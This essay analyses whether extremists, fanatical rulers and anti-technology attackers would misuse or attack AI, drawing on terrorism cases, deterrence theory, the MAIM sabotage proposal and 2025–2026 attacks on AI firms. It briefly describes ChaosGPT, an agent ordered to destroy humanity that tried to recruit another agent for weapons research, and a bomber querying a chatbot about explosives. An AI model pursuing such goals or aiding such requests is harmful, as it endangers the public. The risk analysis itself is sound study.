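The Islamic State used chlorine and mustard agent on battlefields in Iraq and Syria. But in the roughly three years it controlled the Iraqi city of Mosul, it did not touch the highly radioactive material in the city's hospital equipment. Iraqi officials found the material intact after they retook the city in 2017. Nobody knows why the group left it alone, and the reason is rarely clear when a group does not use a weapon. Its members may have failed to recognise the material, been afraid to handle it or had no wish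 to use it.

A few days after the Tokyo attack, the Los Angeles Times (1995) published an argument about why most terrorists avoid mass destruction. A group that claims to fight for the people cannot poison their water and stay popular. It must also fear that a government facing mass destruction will drop the rules that normally limit its police. The article acknowledged that these constraints affect some groups less than others, and they hardly apply to a group that expects everyone outside it to die.

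After Aum's attacks, several public figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with an unconventional weapon within five or ten years. When *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those predictions about a quarter of a century later, no terrorist group had killed even a few hundred people in one attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is fairly strong evidence that few groups both want to use such weapons on a large scale and are able to. It is weaker evidence about motive alone, because groups that wanted to but lacked the means would have left the same record.

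### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring several other people. The most useful public account of his motives is the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, which summarises an affidavit against his alleged accomplice, Daniel Park. It attributes the attack to Bartkus's "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which it explains as the belief that people should not be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist.

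Bartkus's belief is close to strong negative utilitarianism but differs from it on consent. According to the affidavit, he objected to people being born without their consent. A strong negative utilitarian thinks that only suffering matters, so he would not consider the lack of consent a wrong in itself. Bartkus also thought that non-existence was best, and a strong negative utilitarian would agree if every life contained some suffering. Kallenborn and Ackerman's 2023 remark that no violent group had explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism therefore still seems true if read strictly. But it is much less comforting now that someone has carried out a suicide bombing for a closely related belief that has the same implication about whether humanity should continue.

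It is uncertain whether Bartkus wanted to kill everyone. His beliefs suggest that he might have pressed Torres's button, but he attacked a single clinic, and even that attack did not prevent the births he objected to. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, Associated Press, 2025) reports that the clinic was closed and the bomb damaged no embryos.

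They also reported that Bartkus and Park had met in fringe online forums for people opposed to human procreation. The few people who hold such beliefs and are willing to act on them would once have had trouble finding one another. According to the affidavit, Park supplied large quantities of chemicals and stayed at Bartkus's house for two weeks while they ran experiments in the garage. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no trial tested these allegations.

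Three days before Park arrived, Bartkus used an AI chat application to research how to make powerful explosions, according to the Justice Department's description of the application's records. In its summary, the department does not say what the chatbot answered, or whether he learned anything he could not have found with a search engine. He still depended on another person for much of his material. The case is an example of attempted AI misuse by someone with an extreme goal, but it doesn't show that AI made the attack possible.

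### How many killers want the world

One argument from an online forum puts the chance that a malicious person will seize the world through AI at one in eight. It lists three conditions that would all have to hold, gives each a probability of 0.5 and multiplies them:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

The multiplication is valid only if the second probability is estimated assuming the first condition holds, and the third assuming both do. Even then, the result depends on three guesses. It is 51 percent if each condition is given a probability of 0.8, and less than 1 percent if each is given 0.2. Dividing the same story into five conditions at 0.5 each would give about 3 percent, although the actual risk would be the same. The calculation reasonably illustrates that several uncertain steps can still leave a serious risk, but one in eight is not an estimate of that risk.

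One objection to the argument is that mass killers rarely have aims as large and abstract as ruling the world. Most want fame, or revenge on a school, a workplace or an ethnic group. The cases here partly support this. Bartkus attacked one clinic, and even Asahara's deadliest attacks had local purposes.

But the reply concerns people who are very unlikely to end up in charge of a superintelligent AI, such as someone who shoots his former colleagues. The heads of governments and large companies are much more likely to, and they often have abstract, large-scale aims. The reply also depends on people's aims staying the same when their means improve. The example of RISE suggests they don't, since its founders first aimed at the whole world and then settled for a smaller target.

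The essayist Gwern Branwen gives a different reason to think terrorists are less dangerous than their goals imply. In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, he argues that if terrorists really wanted to achieve their stated aims, they would behave very differently. He draws on the political scientist Max Abrahms, who found that terrorist groups rarely get the political concessions they demand, keep using methods that have failed, and often reject peaceful alternatives that might work. Abrahms argues that this is because many people join for friendship and belonging, which the group gives them whether or not it achieves its aims.

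Aum's trips to the Tesla archive suggest that its members enjoyed the project more than they cared about its results. If people with extreme goals are generally like this, most of them will not do the long, dull work that a catastrophe would require. But the cult is also the best counterevidence, because it kept going through repeated failures until a weapon worked. Fox News reported that Danzig and colleagues considered this persistence the key to its success with sarin.

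AI could also help members of these groups choose more effective methods. A man who would never have compared ten plans by himself can ask a chatbot to do it. Whether he gets a useful answer depends on the developer's safeguards. He would also have to want his stated goal enough to follow the advice, and better advice won't change what he does if he joined the group to make friends.

### Motive without ability

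In 2023, the anonymous creator of an AI agent called ChaosGPT told it to destroy humanity, but it had almost no ability to do so. The agent ran on a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model break a goal into tasks and work through them without supervision. ChaosGPT tried to recruit a second AI agent to help it research weapons, but that agent refused.

We can learn very little from the episode about what agents can do now, but perhaps more about people. The creator only had to type a few lines and could hardly have expected to succeed, so the project was probably a joke or a publicity stunt. As AI agents become cheap and common, many more people will be able to give such an order without sacrificing anything. Most of them will not mean it, but a capable agent that obeyed would be just as dangerous as if they did.

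In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps beginners do difficult physical work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading language models of the time with the safety classifiers switched off.

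The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That is reassuring, but so few people succeeded that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The results are compatible with anything from a chance of success about a quarter as high with AI to one about 2.6 times as high. Other measurements leaned towards a benefit:

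- In growing cells, the easiest of the three central tasks, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded and 55 percent of the others. This fell just short of statistical significance.
- The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it included no effect and some harm.

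The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who had the models thought less of them at the end than in the second week. The novices seem to have lacked much the same skills that Danzig thought Aum had lacked, which people learn through hands-on practice.

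The trial measured only capability. None of the participants wanted to hurt anyone, and someone who did might work harder or panic sooner. They were also beginners working alone, so the trial can't show how much AI would help a group like Aum, which had a trained virologist, millions of dollars and several years. Hong and colleagues used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and their result should carry less weight with each new generation. There does not yet seem to be a published trial of this kind with models from 2026.

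### Whether extinction needs someone who wants it

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for the research organisation RAND. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, a pandemic or deliberate changes to the climate. They did not rule this out, but they thought it would be extremely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. An AI would need several things to succeed, including the objective of causing extinction.

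Their analysis concerns an AI's own goals, but a person could give an AI the goal of killing everyone. If they are right that this would take deliberate and sustained effort, an AI that was merely indifferent to people would probably leave survivors, so omnicidal actors would do better with an AI they could direct.

The RAND report does not settle this because it examined only three routes to extinction. Redwood Research assigns most of the risk of extinction to another route, industrial expansion after an AI takeover, which would not require the AIs to want anyone dead.

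## Whether threats and barriers deter such actors

A man who wants everyone dead, or a ruler who would accept that to avoid defeat, may still hold back for any of three reasons, all of which people call deterrence. He may fear the catastrophe itself, as a secure dictator fears an AI that would take his country from him. He may fear what other people would do to him afterwards, which is deterrence by punishment. Or he may expect to fail, which is deterrence by denial. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives economic sanctions as an example of punishment, since they hurt an invader even if he wins. Arming the country he wants to invade is an example of denial, since it makes him less likely to win.

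Punishment deters an actor only if it threatens something he values and can reach him. An omnicidal actor has to fear prison only if he fails, because success would leave nobody to punish him. Suppose he scores the outcomes as before, with 100 if everyone dies and 0 if he holds back, and scores the effort of an attempt at −5. If he doesn't mind prison, he will try whenever his chance of success is above 5 percent. If he scores prison at −50, he will try only above about 37 percent. A barrier that cuts his chance to 2 percent should stop him in both cases, so its builders don't need to know how he feels about prison.

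Denial can work on any actor who notices the barrier, but whether the other two kinds of deterrence work depends on the actor's goal and situation. The entries below are inferred from the actors' goals, not measured.

| Actor | Fear of the catastrophe itself | Fear of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Secure dictator | Strong | Strong, because he has a country to lose |
| Dictator facing ruin | Weak | Weak, because his enemies will take everything anyway |
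| Retributive actor | Strong if he wants to punish his enemies himself, weak if he trusts God to do it | Depends on whether he would die for his cause |
| Omnicidal actor | None, unless he expects survivors | Only of what follows a failed attempt |
| Anti-technology actor | Strong, but he would not build an AI anyway | Depends on what he would give up to stop other people |

### Values that people refuse to trade

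Several rows of the table depend on how much a person would sacrifice for a cause. Psychologists call a value sacred if its holder refuses to trade it for money or other material benefits. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* notes that some researchers measure this with a single question about whether the person would accept such a trade. People who refuse are also more inclined to endorse extreme acts to defend the value, including killing civilians and giving up their own lives. The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges call people "devoted actors" if they are willing to kill and die because a sacred value has become part of their group's identity.

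*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* claims that bargaining over sacred values can backfire, citing the best-known experiments on the question, which Ginges, Atran and two colleagues published in 2007. They presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Every deal required a painful concession, such as giving up land. One version added a material benefit, such as money, and another had the enemy give up something sacred to it. Among participants who regarded the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence against the deal, while the enemy's symbolic sacrifice reduced them.

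The experimenters tested reactions to imaginary offers rather than threats, so people who rejected the offers may still be deterred by punishment. However, *What Sustains Wars*, a review of research on devoted actors, concludes that programmes based mainly on material incentives or punishments "could well backfire". It also acknowledges that the same groups may calculate costs and benefits when they compete for power and resources.

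*Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* comes closer to measuring what people will suffer for a cause. It compared jihadists with three other groups of inmates, about 210 people in all. The jihadists were more willing than the others to make sacrifices in prison for their most cherished value, which was their religion. They were also the only ones who would sacrifice more for that value than for their group. The differences were modest, and jihadists who have been caught may differ from those still at large.

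Threats can also strengthen the motive they are supposed to weaken. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* found that when young Israeli Jews thought about threats to their people's existence, their support for violence had more to do with justice than with what the violence would achieve. According to the paper, this may not hold for other conflicts.

None of these studies covered AI or human extinction. They give good reason to doubt that threats of punishment will reliably stop a devoted actor, but much less reason to doubt that barriers will, because someone who would never sell his homeland can still recognize that an attack is likely to fail.

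### What fanatics will not give up

The fanaticism essay argues that sacred values often make compromise impossible, because the two sides cannot divide what they are fighting over. In Jerusalem, the Al-Aqsa Mosque stands on the holiest site in Judaism, and both sides demand sovereignty over it. Jewish and Muslim fundamentalists have each assassinated leaders of their own who were willing to compromise over the Holy Land.

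According to the essay, a literal belief in heaven and hell makes deterrence impossible, and fanatics may even look forward to war. Tens of thousands of volunteers from more than eighty countries travelled to Syria to join the Islamic State. People are also more likely to believe a fanatic's threats than his promises, since they know he thinks they deserve to suffer. That makes it hard for him to negotiate even if he wants peace.

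That last claim goes too far. A man who expects paradise for killing his enemies may not expect it for dying in a failed attempt. The essay's example of imperial Japan is also evidence against the claim. Japan's government fought on after losing its navy, its air force and the city of Hiroshima, but it surrendered after a second atomic bomb. Its first offer to surrender asked the Allies to preserve the emperor's position, so even a government that regarded surrender as an unthinkable disgrace had something it wanted to save.

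Many extremist organisations also protect their members, their territory and above all their leaders. Osama bin Laden sent other men to die and then hid for almost ten years. After the Lebanese movement Hezbollah fought a war with Israel in 2006, its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said he would not have ordered the capture of Israeli soldiers that started the war if he had known how much destruction would follow. He seems to have been devoted to his cause but still wanted to keep his organisation and country intact.

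The threat of punishment can deter a group that has something to protect and believes restraint will save it. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty to lose, but its leader, Shoko Asahara, expected a police raid whether or not he attacked the subway. Once a leader believes punishment is coming whatever he does, the threat of it no longer gives him a reason to hold back.

### Hitler in 1945 and Castro in 1962

On 19 March 1945, after American troops had crossed the Rhine, Hitler ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industry and supplies on German territory that the enemy could use. He justified this on military grounds, arguing that the enemy would otherwise profit from the installations and would itself leave only scorched earth if it had to retreat. Many Germans would have starved without railways, power stations and food stores, though the order did not call for killing them.

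The evidence that Hitler wanted his people to perish with him comes mainly from Albert Speer, his armaments minister. In a letter to Hitler dated 29 March, and later at his trial and in his memoirs, Speer recalled Hitler saying that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too. Hitler supposedly added that the Germans had proved the weaker people and did not need to keep even the basis for a primitive existence.

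Historians disagree about how far to trust this account, because Speer misrepresented much of his career to save his life and his reputation. They also dispute how much credit he deserves for obstructing the order, most of which was never carried out. He persuaded Hitler to put his ministry in charge of the destruction, but army officers, local officials and factory owners had their own reasons to save bridges and machines.

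Fidel Castro was facing invasion, but not certain defeat, when he wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev on 26 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. He told Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. He said the invasion would be the moment to eliminate that danger for ever, however terrible the solution.

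Khrushchev replied that Castro had proposed a nuclear first strike, and that this would have started a world war. Castro answered on 31 October that he had suggested responding to an invasion, not attacking without provocation. He added that Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them, and that this had not led them to ask for the missiles to be withdrawn. Historians still argue over whether his first letter called for a first strike or for retaliation. In 2010 Castro told the American journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that it had not been worth it.

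Neither Hitler nor Castro clearly preferred human extinction to defeat. Hitler's order concerned only Germany, and Castro wrote only of Cuba's annihilation. But both cases show how threats of punishment can fail to deter. The Allies had little left to threaten Hitler with in March 1945, and an invasion meant to frighten Castro made him more willing to contemplate nuclear war.

In both cases the outcome depended on other people. Hitler needed Germans to blow up their own factories, and Castro needed Khrushchev, who controlled the strategic missiles and was looking for a way to end the crisis. A ruler whose AI could carry out his orders without such people would face one fewer barrier.

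### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

The most discussed proposal for deterrence in AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that is supposed to keep nuclear powers from attacking each other. The paper argues that a state is in danger if a rival builds superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it, in which case everyone may die. Other states should therefore be expected to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a government that foresees this has little reason to start.

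Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down.

For deterrence to work, each side has to observe enough of the other's work to recognise a dangerous project. It must also believe that the other side is able and willing to disrupt its own project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest treating fully automated AI research as a line nobody may cross, because it could quickly produce superintelligence or a loss of control.

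MAIM deters mainly by denial. In nuclear deterrence, a state that strikes first suffers retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state's AI project fails before the state can use the result. The top of the escalation ladder is closer to punishment, because it includes attacks on things other than AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats terrorists differently from states because MAIM assumes rational actors that respond to costs and benefits. A state has large data centres to lose and a population to protect, but a small group may have neither. The strategy therefore relies on limiting what terrorists can do, for example by denying them advanced chips. This makes sense for an omnicidal group, but being a state or a terrorist group doesn't settle whether an actor responds to threats, since Hezbollah has something to lose and a dictator in his last week in power may not.

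### Objections to the scheme

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that MAIM could do more than slow AI down. Better algorithms and chips would gradually let people build the same systems without huge data centres, and then sabotage would have no obvious target. They still think the delay could be useful if people used it to make AI safer.

They are more worried about escalation. If AI companies learned to block cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, a rival could enforce the scheme only with missiles. It might fire them at a data centre in the mistaken belief that a dangerous system was being trained there, which could start a nuclear war. MAIM also restrains only governments that already believe in it, and, as with nuclear deterrence, there is always somebody who hasn't been told.

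Their last worry is that states under MAIM might train AIs to overcome powerful adversaries, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power. But governments would train AIs to favour their own side anyway, so it is unclear how much MAIM would add to this risk.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. MIRI points out that AI research becomes automated step by step, so a government could approach a rival's red line without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. In the MIRI author's experience of war games about superintelligence, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed them down.

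Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also don't think deterrence needs a precisely defined threshold. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid to test the limit. They expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act.

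Mazarr, of the RAND Corporation, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so neither side should face a single moment of defeat. He recommends that both governments make their societies harder to damage and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience rather than trying to limit the pace of AI.

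Resilience would help against many attacks and smaller accidents. It would do much less against an uncontrolled AI able to take over, which a desperate ruler might be willing to unleash.

### A rival that prefers extinction to defeat

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, say the threat would still be useful against a rival that pursues superintelligence at all costs, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and might choose less risky methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions and could consider stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a real state would go that far if it expected such a response, but a ruler who preferred extinction to defeat would.

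The decision model gives a rough idea of how reliable sabotage must be to stop the retributive actor, who values control at 100, extinction at 0 and his enemies' victory at −50. Suppose that pursuing an AI project lowers his payoff by 5 whatever the outcome, and that his enemies win if sabotage succeeds. Even if he has no chance of controlling the AI, he will go ahead unless sabotage works more than 90 percent of the time. If he has an even chance of control, sabotage has to work more than 95 percent of the time. MIRI's objection that sabotage usually only causes delay is therefore especially serious in his case.

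The calculation changes if MAIM restrains his enemies too. Suppose holding back or being sabotaged leaves him in a world where nobody has superintelligence, which he values at 10. Even if nobody tried to stop him, he would no longer want to launch an AI he was sure to lose control of, and he would start a project only if he believed his chance of control was above 15 percent. With an even chance of control, he would still go ahead unless sabotage worked at least 87.5 percent of the time.

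The scheme could still restrain a rival who would rather see humanity end than be defeated, as long as it convinces him that he is not about to be defeated. A promise to stop his opponents may restrain him more than the threat to stop him. Mazarr's proposed assurances could help for the same reason if the rival believed them, though a fanatic convinced that his enemies always lie probably wouldn't.

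An AI agreement cannot save a dictator from rebels who are about to overthrow him, and MAIM offers nothing to an omnicidal actor, who doesn't care whether his side is winning. The threat of sabotage will not deter either of them, so sabotage has to work as a barrier.

A rival of this kind could also deter sabotage. The fanaticism essay suggests that others are more likely to believe fanatics would carry out their nuclear threats. North Korea has deterred other countries from intervening despite an economy of only about $30 billion. If its government said it would answer an attack on its data centre with nuclear weapons, few presidents would want to test the threat. Even a state that isn't fanatical might turn to force. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their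 models.

### Barriers that do not depend on motive

A barrier that stops an attack protects people even if it deters nobody. If a man who wants to kill everyone tries to steal an AI and fails, it doesn't matter whether he believed in heaven, feared prison or hated life. Barriers are therefore especially useful against people whose goals are unknown or who lie about them.

One barrier is security for model weights. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights gets the result of the developer's work without repeating it. The developer cannot get the copy back, so security has to prevent the theft. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax and said that well-resourced nations could access their information. Security also cannot restrict access to models whose developers have already published the weights.

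*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that MAIM, which relies on mutual sabotage, largely requires security strong enough to keep AI out of the hands of non-state actors but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and sabotage it. Security at that level might stop a small cult, but a fanatical government with good hackers could still get in and steal the model. Security strong enough to keep that government out might also make it harder for everyone else to stop the project. International inspections could ease this conflict by letting governments check a project without breaking into it.

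Control of computing power is a barrier to actors who want to build an AI themselves. Frontier development needs hardware worth billions of dollars in large data centres that are hard to hide, and the best chips come from fragile supply chains that powerful states could block. MIRI proposes early limits, on the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, so that governments would not have to judge how capable a secret model was. These limits would delay some of the benefits of AI for everyone.

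Chip controls weaken as algorithms improve, for the same reason Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give against MAIM. They also do less to stop someone who steals a model than someone who trains one, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. They can't do much about a government that makes its own chips.

Developers also have to guard against the people they employ. Vetting, unlike the other barriers, is meant to discover what a person wants, but it is bad at finding rare and well-hidden motives. British security officers cleared the spy Klaus Fuchs more than once. If one of a company's 5,000 employees wants everyone dead, a test that catches 90 percent of such people and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others would flag about 100 innocent employees and could still miss the dangerous one. A rule that no single employee can copy the weights or change the AI's goals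 does not depend on knowing anyone's motives, though it fails if enough people conspire or if the dangerous person is the owner.

A barrier also has to hold against every attempt. If each attempt to steal a dangerous AI had a 2 percent chance of success, 50 independent attempts would give about a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeded. People who expect to fail may not try, but Aum's members kept trying after years of failure. Punishment can help even when it doesn't deter, because someone imprisoned after a first attempt will find it hard to make a second.

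## Whether such actors would try to stop AI development

Someone who attacks an AI company may hate technology, want to be the only one who has AI, or believe that AI is about to kill everyone. Different things would make these attackers stop, but their attacks can look the same. So can the statements that follow, because anyone can claim to be protecting humanity from AI.

An anti-technology actor objects to AI even if it does exactly what its owners want. Lubrano's book *Stop the Machines* (2025) identifies three main groups behind anti-technology violence: insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. They disagree about nearly everything except their opposition to technology, and a safer AI would satisfy none of them. Lubrano's *Back to Basics* (2025) analyses an issue of the anarchist magazine *325*, which describes advanced technology as a "mega-machine" that enslaves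 and alienates people. A reader who accepted this might find a reliable AI more alarming than a faulty one, because more people would use it.

A second kind of attacker expects a rival's AI to end his cause for good. Suppose the leader of a religious movement believes that an American company will soon have an AI able to make secular government permanent. He has a strong reason to attack the company's data centres while his own engineers work on an AI that would impose his scriptures. Under the values used earlier for a retributive actor, sabotage was better than waiting, but building an AI was much better than either. No group is publicly known to have done this with AI. The nearest precedents come from states. Israel, for example, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when by most accounts it already had nuclear weapons.

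Such a leader might also call for a worldwide halt to AI, and sound sincere. One way to test his sincerity would be to offer him a ban that inspectors also enforced in his own laboratories. An anti-technology actor should accept that ban, but this leader would refuse it or cheat.

The third attacker fears an AI catastrophe and thinks violence is justified to prevent it. He may like technology in general, and he would stop if he became convinced that AI was safe or that governments had the danger under control. He is included here only because he is willing to kill, since he doesn't want anyone to suffer or humanity to die out.

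### When an omnicidal actor would want AI stopped

An omnicidal actor who thinks AI may kill everyone has a reason to let its development continue, since AI might achieve his goal for him. He may instead want to stop it if he expects AI to make humanity safer, for example by designing vaccines quickly or helping people settle other planets.

His choice then depends on how patient he is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of dying out each year without advanced AI, and that advanced AI brings a one-time 10 percent risk of extinction but removes all later risk if people survive. Over 50 years, extinction is about twice as likely with AI (10 percent against 5). Over 500 years, it is about four times as likely without it (39 percent against 10). The two risks are equal at about 105 years, which is longer than he is likely to live, so a man who wants to see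 the end himself would do better not to interfere with AI.

A strong negative utilitarian cares about all future suffering and might well plan centuries ahead. He could also fear that AI would fill space with beings that suffer. But if he thinks AI is dangerous only when developers are careless, he can do more for his goal by undermining their safety measures than by stopping their work.

People who want humans to go extinct to protect nature may object to AI because it could destroy the forests too. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a 1989 notice in the *Earth First! Journal* that called for research on a virus that would eliminate humans and no other species.

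### Lawful opposition

Supporting a pause in AI development, or strict regulation of it, is neither hostile nor extreme. The employees of AI companies who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 made their case peacefully, and since they build AI for a living, they evidently don't want to abolish technology. Fearing an AI catastrophe doesn't make someone dangerous either, and that fear is common among scientists and developers.

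Much lawful opposition has nothing to do with catastrophe. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) mentions that Arizona's attorney general told local officials they needed more time to study how a huge proposed data centre would affect water and electricity supplies. A township in Michigan has a moratorium on data centres. Ordinary government actions like these can delay a project.

Lubrano (2026) writes in *War Against Technology* that even people who want to dismantle the whole technological system are not necessarily violent, since some pursue that aim legally. He warns that treating critics as terrorists would confirm the extremists' claim that technology serves surveillance and oppression.

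American security agencies may already be treating peaceful protest as a sign of "anti-technology extremism". In Hedges's interview *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*, the journalist Daniel Boguslaw discusses more than 1,000 pages of the agencies' unpublished reports on such extremism. He says their lists of suspicious activities include things that peaceful protesters do. Hedges and Boguslaw also claim that the agencies manufacture threats to grow. That claim is too strong, because some of the violence is real, but Boguslaw could still be right about the lists.

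### Kaczynski and his Mexican admirers

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, sent and planted bombs from 1978 to 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. His victims included a computer scientist, a geneticist, a computer shop owner, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist. In 1995 the *Washington Post* printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he promised to stop killing if a major newspaper published it. He argued that modern technology is a single system that nobody can reform piece by piece, so people must bring it all down.

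In the manifesto, Kaczynski also wrote that people might come to depend on intelligent machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. If a small elite kept control of the machines instead, it would no longer need everyone else and might decide to exterminate them. He therefore rejected both controlled and uncontrolled AI, as the anti-technology actor in the decision model does.

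Ted Kaczynski's motives went beyond the political theory in his manifesto. In a 1971 journal entry that prosecutors later quoted, he wrote that he wanted personal revenge and did not expect to accomplish anything by it. The theory may have been sincere, but he had a reason to kill before he published any of it.

Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS, roughly "individualists tending towards the wild") appeared in Mexico in 2011 and drew on his ideas. In August that year, a parcel bomb it sent injured two academics at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. ITS said it was attacking nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. The group hated technology and also feared a technological catastrophe. It warned that tiny machines might one day copy themselves without human help and consume life on Earth, and it condemned the wider effort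 to dominate nature.

Lubrano also says ITS killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011. This probably refers to Ernesto Méndez Salinas, a biotechnologist whose shooting the group claimed more than a year later. Such a late claim is weak evidence, since a group that wants to be feared benefits from taking credit for murders committed by others.

ITS claimed 48 attacks across Central and South America before its activity declined. In its later statements, it gave up on the revolution Kaczynski had called for and expressed contempt for humanity in general. By then it was no longer really trying to stop technology.

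### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Nobody keeps a full count of violence against technology. Lubrano notes that existing databases file much of it under headings such as "anarchist" or "right-wing". The best-documented attacks connected with AI since late 2025 are these:

| Date | Place | What happened | Evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Arson at the building site of an AI data centre | Anarchists accused the owner of complicity in surveillance and genocide |
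| January 2026 | Berlin | Sabotage of power cables cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses | The anarchist Vulkangruppe cited fossil fuels and AI's use of electricity |
| 6 April 2026 | Indianapolis | 13 shots at a city councillor's front door | A note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" |
| 10 April 2026 | San Francisco | Firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | A document about AI and human extinction, though the defence cites psychosis |
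| 21 June 2026 | Mesa, Arizona | Explosion at a substation that powers a data centre | None made public |

The French and German attackers objected to AI, but also to war, surveillance and the oil industry. If AI had never existed, they would probably have set fire to other targets. The Vulkangruppe has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, most of them before the current AI boom.

The Indianapolis shooting is more closely tied to AI, but it may have been about a single data centre. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a city commission had approved the $500 million project in the councillor's district five days before the shooting. He supported it, but residents had complained about water, electricity and pollution. He and his eight-year-old son were asleep during the shooting. Police had arrested no one by late October.

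The San Francisco case shows fear of catastrophe most clearly. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, travelled from Texas and threw the firebomb at about 3:37 a.m., setting fire to a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found a document on him that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors. One part was headed "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction".

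He has pleaded not guilty. In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). This need not contradict the prosecutors, since a severely ill man can still choose his target because of his beliefs about AI. Police were also looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026), but nothing public establishes that she helped him.

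It is easy to read too much into the Mesa case. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* reports that a grand jury indicted a 23-year-old man, whom prosecutors accuse of trying to attach an explosive device to a circuit breaker. The prosecutors' public account gives no motive. He may have wanted to stop AI or had a grievance against the electricity company.

McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, examined the record of anti-AI violence for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to Exame's summary, McCabe classified both April attacks in the United States as terrorism but found no link between the attackers and no organisation behind them. Neither attack killed anyone.

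Threats are far more common than attacks. World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳* cites a CNN review of more than 100 police reports, which describe dozens of threats over data centres, very few of which led to violence. Some of the people making threats had the wrong target. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* describes a Californian builder who received abusive calls at two in the morning from strangers who thought his crew was building a data centre, when it was actually building houses.

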